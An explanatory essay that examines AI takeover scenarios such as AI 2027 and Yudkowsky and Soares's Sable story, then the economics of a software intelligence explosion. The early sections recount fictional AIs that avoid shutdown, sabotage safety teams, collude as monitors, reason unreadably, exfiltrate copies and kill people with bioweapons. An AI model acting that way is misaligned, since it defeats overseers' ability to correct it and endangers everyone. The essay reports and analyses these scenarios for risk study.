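# How plausible are fast capability gains and physical expansion in AI catastrophe scenarios?

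## The scenarios and the three assumptions under dispute

An AI catastrophe scenario describes step by step how people could lose control of AI systems and what would happen to people afterwards. Losing control means no longer being able to correct or stop AI systems that act against people's wishes. The systems in these scenarios are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. They are usually also superintelligent, which means they far exceed the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

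Researchers have argued over such scenarios for decades, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 the argument reached the evening news. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the public debate to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Many critics of such estimates accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that events could then move as fast, or as smoothly, as the scenarios require.

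### Two stories of takeover

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a possible future month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario has a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, and a "race" ending, in which they die.

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, tries to automate its own research. By early 2026 AI assistants make its algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) 50% faster. In January 2027 a model named Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it for OpenBrain's rival, DeepCent. In March Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which the authors equate with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold,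 because other parts of the research are bottlenecks and extra coding labour helps less and less. By June the speed-up is tenfold.

Automated research follows in August or September (the scenario's milestone table and narrative differ by a month). Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and with 300,000 copies of it OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it, so it develops the goals of doing more research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October. DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

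Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, and *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

By 2028 nobody has died, and Agent-5 is advising politicians and generals, who nearly always take its advice. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AI does the planning, human workers do the building and the usual regulations don't apply. Most of the new capacity is used to build more, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries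 make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Its goal is supposed to be that everyone flourishes, but is actually a compromise between the goals of its two misaligned predecessors. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the remaining people are in its way. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

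The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they have since revised their forecasts. They also thought that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a simpler story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), with one AI system and its copies instead of the arms race and treaty between rival machines in *AI 2027*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In their story, a company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its aims, gets copies of itself onto computers outside the company's control, and acquires money and human helpers over the internet. It spreads an engineered disease that causes cancers.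 The survivors rely more and more on AI for treatments and labour, which gives Sable the machines it lacked. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only late in the plot, and humanity does not survive that step. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI akin to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, since it can copy itself instantly, think faster and work without rest.

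### What the critics dispute

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or more. To assume a rapid jump in ability is to assume a fast takeoff. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff of nine months, from the automated coder in March to superintelligence in December. It is driven by a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI is improving AI software. This acceleration would continue even if the stock of computer chips stayed fixed.

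The size of the jump in dispute depends on how one defines superintelligence. Alexander sets a demanding test in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where a superintelligence with its own labs and factories could advance technology in one year by as much as would otherwise take a century. An AI might beat human experts in many contests and still fall well short of that.

Fast physical expansion assumes an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines without human labour. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, the robot zones are doubling in about a year by the end of 2028, and faster still while they can trade with the human economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says he is sceptical about very fast automation, but adds that his co-authors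 have done their homework and that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against their work.

Cooperation among AI systems here covers two different kinds of collusion, meaning AI systems acting together against the interests of the people they work for. In the first, Agent-4 is one of the monitors that OpenBrain sets over Agent-5, and it covers for its successor. In the second, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 strike a bargain even though they come from hostile countries and want different things. Someone could easily believe in the first and not the second, because Agent-4 built Agent-5 to share its aims, whereas two rivals need some way to be sure that neither will cheat. In the scenario, the rivals solve this by jointly designing Consensus-1, and each side watches the other replace its old system.

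### Containing a step and needing it

A scenario can contain a step that it doesn't need, meaning that the ending could come about without it. Criticism of a step matters more if the scenario needs that step.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three assumptions has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others. A scenario that includes all three then has at most a 12.5% chance of happening, and each further detail lowers that figure. The catastrophe itself could be more likely, because other scenarios may lead to the same outcome. But if every scenario that ends in catastrophe requires one particular assumption, the chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 50%.

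Sceptics often multiply the probabilities of the steps in the chain in this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander calls this a reasonable answer to the basic case for danger, but replies that it is hard to make the numbers work without leaving at least a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare scenario within ten years. He gives no calculation for that minimum, and any calculation would depend on which steps belong in the chain.

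The plot of *AI 2027* depends on some details much more than others. Readers tend to balk at Agent-5's superhuman persuasiveness, but *AI 2027* notes that the plot would work as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A proof that superhuman persuasion is impossible would therefore barely affect the scenario. The plot depends more on "neuralese", the scenario's term for reasoning in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, which the models use from Agent-3 onwards. *AI 2027* concedes that if the models kept reasoning in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

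The dates also help sort the three disputed assumptions. The authors put the loss of human control around December 2027. The jump in ability and the collusion between Agent-4 and its successor come before that date, while the robots and the bargain with DeepCent-2 come after it. Showing that factories cannot multiply so quickly would therefore undo the killing of 2030, which does seem to depend on them, but not the events of 2027. Alexander describes a misaligned superintelligence as wanting its own industrial base so that it can kill people "without the lights going out". This is usually called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines, mines, power and chip factories to survive and grow without human work.

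### Three outcomes

People who argue about "AI doom" often have different endings in mind. Extinction is the death of everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a slightly wider category, events that kill all or almost all humans. Takeover means AI systems gain decisive power over human governments, whether or not people survive. Lasting loss of human influence is a broader category in which people may live, even comfortably, but their wishes no longer shape what happens. A takeover would cause this, but so could gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of on them, without any system seizing power. Alexander compares gradual disempowerment to the way kings and nobles gradually became less important in the modern era.

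*AI 2027* includes all three, which may be one reason readers confuse them. By 2028 the AI systems have effective control of both governments. In 2029 most people live on a luxurious basic income while their leaders perform a "charade" of leading. Extinction comes a year later, in a chapter titled "Takeover", although takeover in the sense just given happened long before.

The same confusion affects published probabilities. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, as giving both a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within twenty years and a risk of more than 50% "of the existential threat". Hinton may have changed his mind between the two remarks, or he may have been answering two different questions.

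### The quarrel over takeoff, and the present camps

The idea of a rapid jump in AI capability goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each round of improvement might take a week or a decade, depending on how much harder the next improvement is to find.

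The debate turned to speed in 2008, when Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI could improve its own design. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in power. Hanson thought ability comes from many separate pieces of knowledge, which firms develop piecemeal and trade with one another. On that view, growth might speed up sharply, as it did with farming and again with industry, but the gains would be spread across a whole economy, and no small team would overtake everyone else.

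Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, restated the gradual view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that before anyone builds an AI with some astonishing effect, someone will have built a slightly worse one with a slightly less astonishing effect. He gave little weight to the evolutionary comparison, because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their skill with technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for useful ability. He also proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be several times faster than any growth the world economy has known.

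Christiano's yardstick measures output, while the definition of takeoff given earlier measures ability, and ability can jump before output does. In Alexander's account of *AI 2027*, most of the jump happens inside a data center, with the world outside "otherwise unchanged", and the economy starts to change only once superintelligence exists. Hanson's and Christiano's arguments for gradual progress are strongest against a jump that depends on the wider economy, with AI helping to build the chip factories that make better AI. Whether software alone can produce the jump is a separate question.

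Bensinger and colleagues offer newer evidence for a jump in capability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human ability. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve in other fields, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won, and few problems in research or industry allow this.

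Opinion falls into several overlapping camps. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in human extinction, and Alexander guesses that they put the odds at 95–99%. He counts himself among the moderates, who put the odds of catastrophe at about 5% to 30% and look for incremental safeguards. A third group expects very quick progress but no intelligence explosion. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* takes this position. It agrees that AI research will become automatable but argues that progress will then be limited by computing power for experiments, which extra automated researchers cannot supply. Others worry mainly about gradual disempowerment, which does not require a sudden jump in capabilities.

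Others reject extinction as a near-term prospect. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that AI carries many real risks and says that absurd end-of-the-world fantasies have made matters worse. Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

### Kaveh's complaint

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer in this last group of critics, objects to how the scenarios are written as much as to what they predict. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, but argues that writers who predict extinction think their work is done once they have established those two points. According to Kaveh, they spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three vague paragraphs".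 Kaveh suspects them of treating the physical world as one more computer to hack, as if an AI could duplicate global supply chains overnight or prepare a worldwide attack that nobody notices. Most of the essay is about materials and logistics.

The complaint is fair about the proportions of *AI 2027*, which gives 2027 twelve chapters, one for each month, but gives 2028, 2029 and 2030 one each and covers the killing in about two sentences. It is less fair about the substance. The robot build-out takes two years and happens in full view, with government permission and human labour, so it is neither overnight nor secret. By the time Consensus-1 releases its weapons, it already runs the armed forces and most of industry, so the exact method of killing hardly matters. The least developed part of the story is 2028, when an economy of robots appears within about a year of the first superintelligence.

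Kaveh also attacks an analogy that both sets of authors use. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will play, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. Kaveh answers that the physical world differs from a chessboard because friction and shortages of material constrain even the cleverest player. A simpler objection is that both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and a weaker player who starts with enough extra ones will win. In a contest with an AI, people start with all the power stations, mines, factories and armies, so the analogy holds only if the AI has already acquired a good share of them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable gets its share by making people dependent on it, while in *AI 2027* governments hand most of it over.

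## How automated AI research could speed itself up

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no measure of how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, and much of the current disagreement over a software intelligence explosion is about what values to use in it.

Software here means everything that makes an AI system capable apart from the chips: learning algorithms, training data and techniques for using a finished model. The research institute Epoch AI measures software progress by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls to a tenth, software has become ten times as efficient. The same chips can then train a better model or, if running models also becomes similarly more efficient, run more copies. If the models are doing the research,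 either change lets them do more of it, which makes software more efficient and repeats the cycle.

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. A company could replace every researcher with AI, get a large one-off boost and then see progress slow down again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, notes that some people treat full automation as enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but it reserves that term for cases in which AI systems suffice to make progress accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute.

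### The growth equation

The usual model looks like this:

growth rate of software = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, R is research effort and a is a constant. The growth rate is proportional, such as 10% a month. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.6, it multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5, because researchers duplicate work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast good ideas run out. At β = 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same research effort produces half the growth rate.

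While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on S, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting S in place of R merges the two exponents:

growth rate of software ∝ S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The loop therefore accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1.

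The same ratio, r = λ/β, can be estimated from history. Suppose research effort doubles every year and software improves at a steady rate. The rate stays steady only if the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when software doubles λ/β times a year. So r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

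If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the eleventh takes half a month, and the first ten, which together make software about a thousand times as efficient, take seven and a half months. Infinitely many doublings would take only about fifteen months in total, so under the equation, software would become infinitely efficient by then. Something would stop this growth first, but the equation doesn't include any such limit.

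If β is raised to 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. The first ten doublings take nearly seventeen months in total, and the eleventh takes 2.8 months.

The "explosion" and "fizzle" cases differ less than their names suggest. Over a thousandfold improvement, the difference is a bit more than a factor of two, and a big enough boost at the start can outweigh it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. More productive research can speed up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be very fast in a system that doesn't amplify itself, and a system can cross the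 threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### Forethought's simulation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. Software had probably improved faster than the workforce had grown, which suggests an r above 1.

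Their publisher, the research organisation Forethought, then simulated what would happen next. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins on the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour. The simulation holds the stock of chips fixed from then on and includes no pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Its result depends mainly on three parameters.

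One factor is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, relying heavily on people's guesses. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress as a whole about 5 times faster. When the interviewers asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the resulting estimate was 14 times. The estimate isn't very solid, since it nearly triples depending on how the question is asked, but nobody has managed a workforce like this, so it is hard to see who would know better.

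For r, Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and it put the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%. The remaining parameter is how much software can improve before it reaches the limit of what the same chips can do. Forethought estimated this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a millionfold to a ten-quadrillionfold improvement). About four of those orders of magnitude would make AI training as efficient as human learning. Forethought admits that the rest is mostly guesswork. The simulation models the approach to the limit by lowering r slightly with every doubling until it reaches zero.

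Forethought then ran the model with many random combinations of these values. In about 60% of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years' worth did. A year's worth of progress means what better software and more chips have together produced per year recently. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, from the first version of ChatGPT.

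Forethought concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than now and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a new paradigm. The 3-times figure is fairly robust. The 30-times limit depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling on software improvement. At a recent pace of about tenfold a year, thirty years of progress would be thirty orders of magnitude, nearly twice as many as the most generous ceiling allows. Anyone who thinks software could improve much further than that has no reason to accept the 30-times limit.

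The takeoff in *AI 2027* is towards the fast end of this range. Forethought roughly estimates that the simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario.

The simulation also shows why r deserves less attention than it gets. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to eleven days. Starting from there, and ignoring the ceiling, the case above with r = 1.2 reaches a thousandfold improvement in about twelve weeks, and the case with r = 0.8 reaches it in a little over six months. If a thousandfold improvement is enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, both cases would count as a fast takeoff, so showing that r is below 1 would rule out runaway growth but not a fast takeoff.

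A simpler reason to doubt the infinities is that a real company has to train a new model before it benefits from a discovery, while the growth equation assumes that every discovery makes the researchers better at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can race towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly to zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the generation time stays constant. If every trip took three months, and efficiency doubled on the first, quadrupled on the second, rose eightfold on the third and so on, efficiency would never become infinite, but after two years the difference would hardly matter to people living through it. Forethought also ran a version in which AI developers use part of their software gains to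 shorten training runs, and its conclusions about threefold and tenfold speed-ups still held.

### When the chips stay fixed

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. *AI 2027* accounts for this, but critics think the need for chips would slow research much more than the scenario assumes.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, giving labour and computing power equal weight:

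Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the formula Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is cognitive labour, with today's amounts all set to 1. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace chips. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input sets a hard limit. For example, if ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows without end, and Y approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers on today's chips would therefore make software improve at most 32 times as fast as it does now.

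The limit moves a great deal with small changes in ρ:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no limit |

As the pace approaches its limit, more or better researchers make hardly any difference, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must slow down. This means that if ρ is at all below zero, the acceleration eventually ends, even if r was well above 1 when it began. The important question for a catastrophe scenario is whether the acceleration ends before or after AI becomes superintelligent.

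Forethought's simulation of the explosion assumed ρ = 0, although Forethought had called that value probably a bit too high in an analysis of bottlenecks published four months earlier. In that analysis, it considered values between −0.2 and 0 most likely and argued that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour already gives a pace three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. The simulation's starting point also fits poorly with ρ = 0, because it assumes that 900 times the labour makes software progress 8 times as fast, when even ρ = −0.2 would predict about 10 times. Scarce chips or researchers getting in one another's way could explain such a low figure equally well. If scarce chips are the cause, the formula limits progress to about 15 times today's pace,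 less than double the speed at which the simulation starts.

### Can researchers stand in for chips?

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Epoch AI's researchers originally supported the objection with a 2014 estimate by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7 in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a top speed of about 6 times the present speed. Forethought reports that estimates of ρ in the economics literature range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit somewhere between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

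Factory studies of how easily labour replaces capital are a questionable guide to AI laboratories. They typically compare firms whose ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, while automated research would add workers who are smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers surveyed for another forecast guessed that raising every colleague to the level of the company's best would speed up progress sixfold. Economists also find that labour replaces capital more easily over long periods, possibly because people invent ways of working that suit whatever has become plentiful. Automated researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in this way within days.

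Forethought also thinks the low limits are implausible. It argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely get more than a sixfold speed-up from today's chips by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early and optimising every layer of the code. This is an appeal to intuition, as Forethought more or less concedes when it suggests that a sceptic could accept a low limit and defend it.

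Data from AI companies support opposite conclusions, depending on which computing input matters for research. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compare how much they spent on researchers and on computing as prices changed. If the input that matters is raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, which means labour can replace chips so easily that a limited supply of chips puts no ceiling on progress. If the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but the margin of error includes zero, and at an elasticity of zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

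The conflict comes from two ways of defining the price of computing. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies needed the two in fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on people. They didn't, which suggests that one can substitute for the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Companies still shifted spending towards computing, as they would if nothing could replace it. The data are too limited to settle the question because they cover only four companies, and the figures for research computing apply a single ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year.

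Forethought answers that experiments near the scale of frontier training runs can't be essential. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet software kept improving. Forethought also notes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments at any given level of ability rises during an intelligence explosion even without new chips. That is true, but it helps little if the useful experiments are those close to the frontier, because the frontier advances too.

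### Where the past progress came from

Epoch AI's analysis of software progress shows how uncertain the measurements used in this debate are. Its best guess is that software has become about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. Estimates based on published models have error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Progress is hard to measure because almost nobody knows exactly how much computing went into commercial models, and tests of ability stop being useful as models learn to pass them.

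Better data may account for much of these gains. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text, text written by other models and purpose-built practice tasks, and they spend billions of dollars on this. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This kind of gain doesn't always help at the frontier, because it requires a better model to copy from.

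Another part of the gain may have come from making models bigger. Some inventions that hardly help small models help large ones enormously. Epoch AI cites experiments that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computing. Extrapolating the trend to models at the 2024–25 frontier gives a factor of over 20,000. Most of that factor came from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

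If a large part of the last decade's rapid software improvement came from applying two old ideas with more chips, a statistician might wrongly credit that part to the growing number of researchers. The number of chips stays fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so that source of progress would dry up. Existing models of the explosion leave this out and therefore overstate r.

The experiments behind this use at most 10^18 operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the models they are supposed to explain, and they leave out post-training. Scale also cannot explain why AI improved so much in a year when training compute barely grew. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause of that improvement.

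Eth and Davidson pointed out a problem that partly offsets this. Existing estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, which is too cautious. If the true figure is tenfold, r should be higher. Epoch AI describes the increase in r as several-fold, but by the definition given earlier it is about twofold, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is 1.6. If half of those 3.3 doublings actually came from scaling up, r would return to about its original value. Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely than it did before the analysis, but doesn't rule it out.

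The role of data quality in this argument is less clear than that of scale, because it depends on how the data improves. Automated researchers can't easily speed up progress that requires hiring thousands of specialists to write practice problems, but they can speed up progress that comes from better filtering and from text that models write themselves. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes an experiment he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Data accounted for more, and the datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts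 in anything else, so Patel expects AI to take it over. The result covers only public data and one stage of training, so it is weak evidence about the practice tasks on which companies now spend so much.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam calculates that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He illustrates this with the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which breaks the loop into links and tracks how much of a change each link passes on to the next.

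Naam estimates the loop's strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. At that strength, each improvement leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so the gains shrink at each step rather than exploding. Together, the later improvements still add a useful 11% to 25% to the original gain.

A loop that is "five to ten times too weak" may be closer to strong enough than it sounds, because the strengths of its links multiply and modest weaknesses can produce a large gap. For example, if each of three links passes on half of any change, the loop's strength is one eighth, which is within Naam's range. Doubling the strength of each link would close the gap.

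Noah Smith summarises the observations behind Naam's case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam observes that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating, but this point is now weaker, because the evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed.

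According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more research spending than the last, and they conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. This gives Naam's view only limited support, because ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero, which Forethought also assumes in its simulation. To stop the loop from accelerating, β must be larger than λ.

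A bigger difficulty is that Naam and Forethought describe different periods. Naam's figure comes from data about today's research, in which people still do much of the work and slow down the rest. Forethought's simulation starts after AI has replaced the last human researcher. A loop can be far too weak to run away while people remain its slowest part and strong enough once they are gone, so Naam's number and an r of 1.2 could both be right. Naam's number is still a reason to doubt that the loop is about to run away under current conditions. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

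Two of the economists behind the model draw a less confident conclusion. In a research note published by METR (2026), they write that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in models' capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. They say an acceleration might stall because of shortages of data, chips or experiments, or because AI is good at research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also call their own choice of parameters very loose, and the same caution applies to anyone else who puts numbers into the model, including Naam.

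### Can anyone check AI research automatically?

In 2026 AI systems went from solving some open problems in mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research will go the same way, and expects superintelligence by 2030. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, because a model can then practise thousands of times and learn from each result. Patel thinks computers can check the results of AI research too.

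In one respect, AI research may suit AI better than mathematics does. Toby Ord has pointed out that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. That is a serious lack for mathematicians, who want understanding. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, and according to Patel they have needed little new theory over the past fifteen years. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already known. If much progress comes from combining known ideas, tireless systems that have read very widely should find many advances that people have missed. In terms of the growth equation, Patel is arguing that λ is high and β is low.

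One reader objected that anyone who uses AI all day can see how often it fails. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at most work and that it can't, for example, edit his videos. But his claim only requires AI to automate machine learning research. If AI gets very good at that, the research will produce AI that is good at other things. He expects as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this is about six years of progress in one. That speedup falls between Forethought's threefold and tenfold figures, so Patel's forecast sounds wild mainly because he expects it so soon.

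Cindy Wu made a better objection, which is that before a machine can optimize for a target, somebody has to define the target well enough that the machine can't score highly by cheating. Wu thinks that turning fuzzy ideas about intelligence into such targets is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel skips it by assuming AI will automate the data.

Patel replies that good targets already exist. During pre-training, developers measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which a computer can calculate exactly. Other measures would suit any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once, whereas a trick that games one test would not. Researchers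 built the transformer to beat the record in machine translation, and it turned out to generate images as well.

This answers Wu on whether the targets exist, but it leaves out how much computing power it takes to use them. A computer can check a written proof with little computation. Checking whether a new training method leads to a model that learns video games faster requires training the model, and finding out whether the method works at the frontier may require training a very large one. Patel's most impressive example, a model trained only on text up to 1700, would need an entire training run for every attempt. So AI research has right answers to check against, but each check may use up the chips that the sceptics say are scarce. Predicting unseen text is the exception, as long as results on small models carry over to large ones.

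### What the forecasts turn on

Most of the disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what happens at large scale. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can support a vast number of useful tests, labour can replace computing, and Patel's comparison with mathematics is fairly good. If they don't, the pessimistic elasticity is the right one, and a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

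Forethought's best evidence on the other side is that software kept improving while experiments near the frontier became rarer. But this would also happen if much of the improvement came from scaling up a few old inventions, as Epoch AI suspects, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

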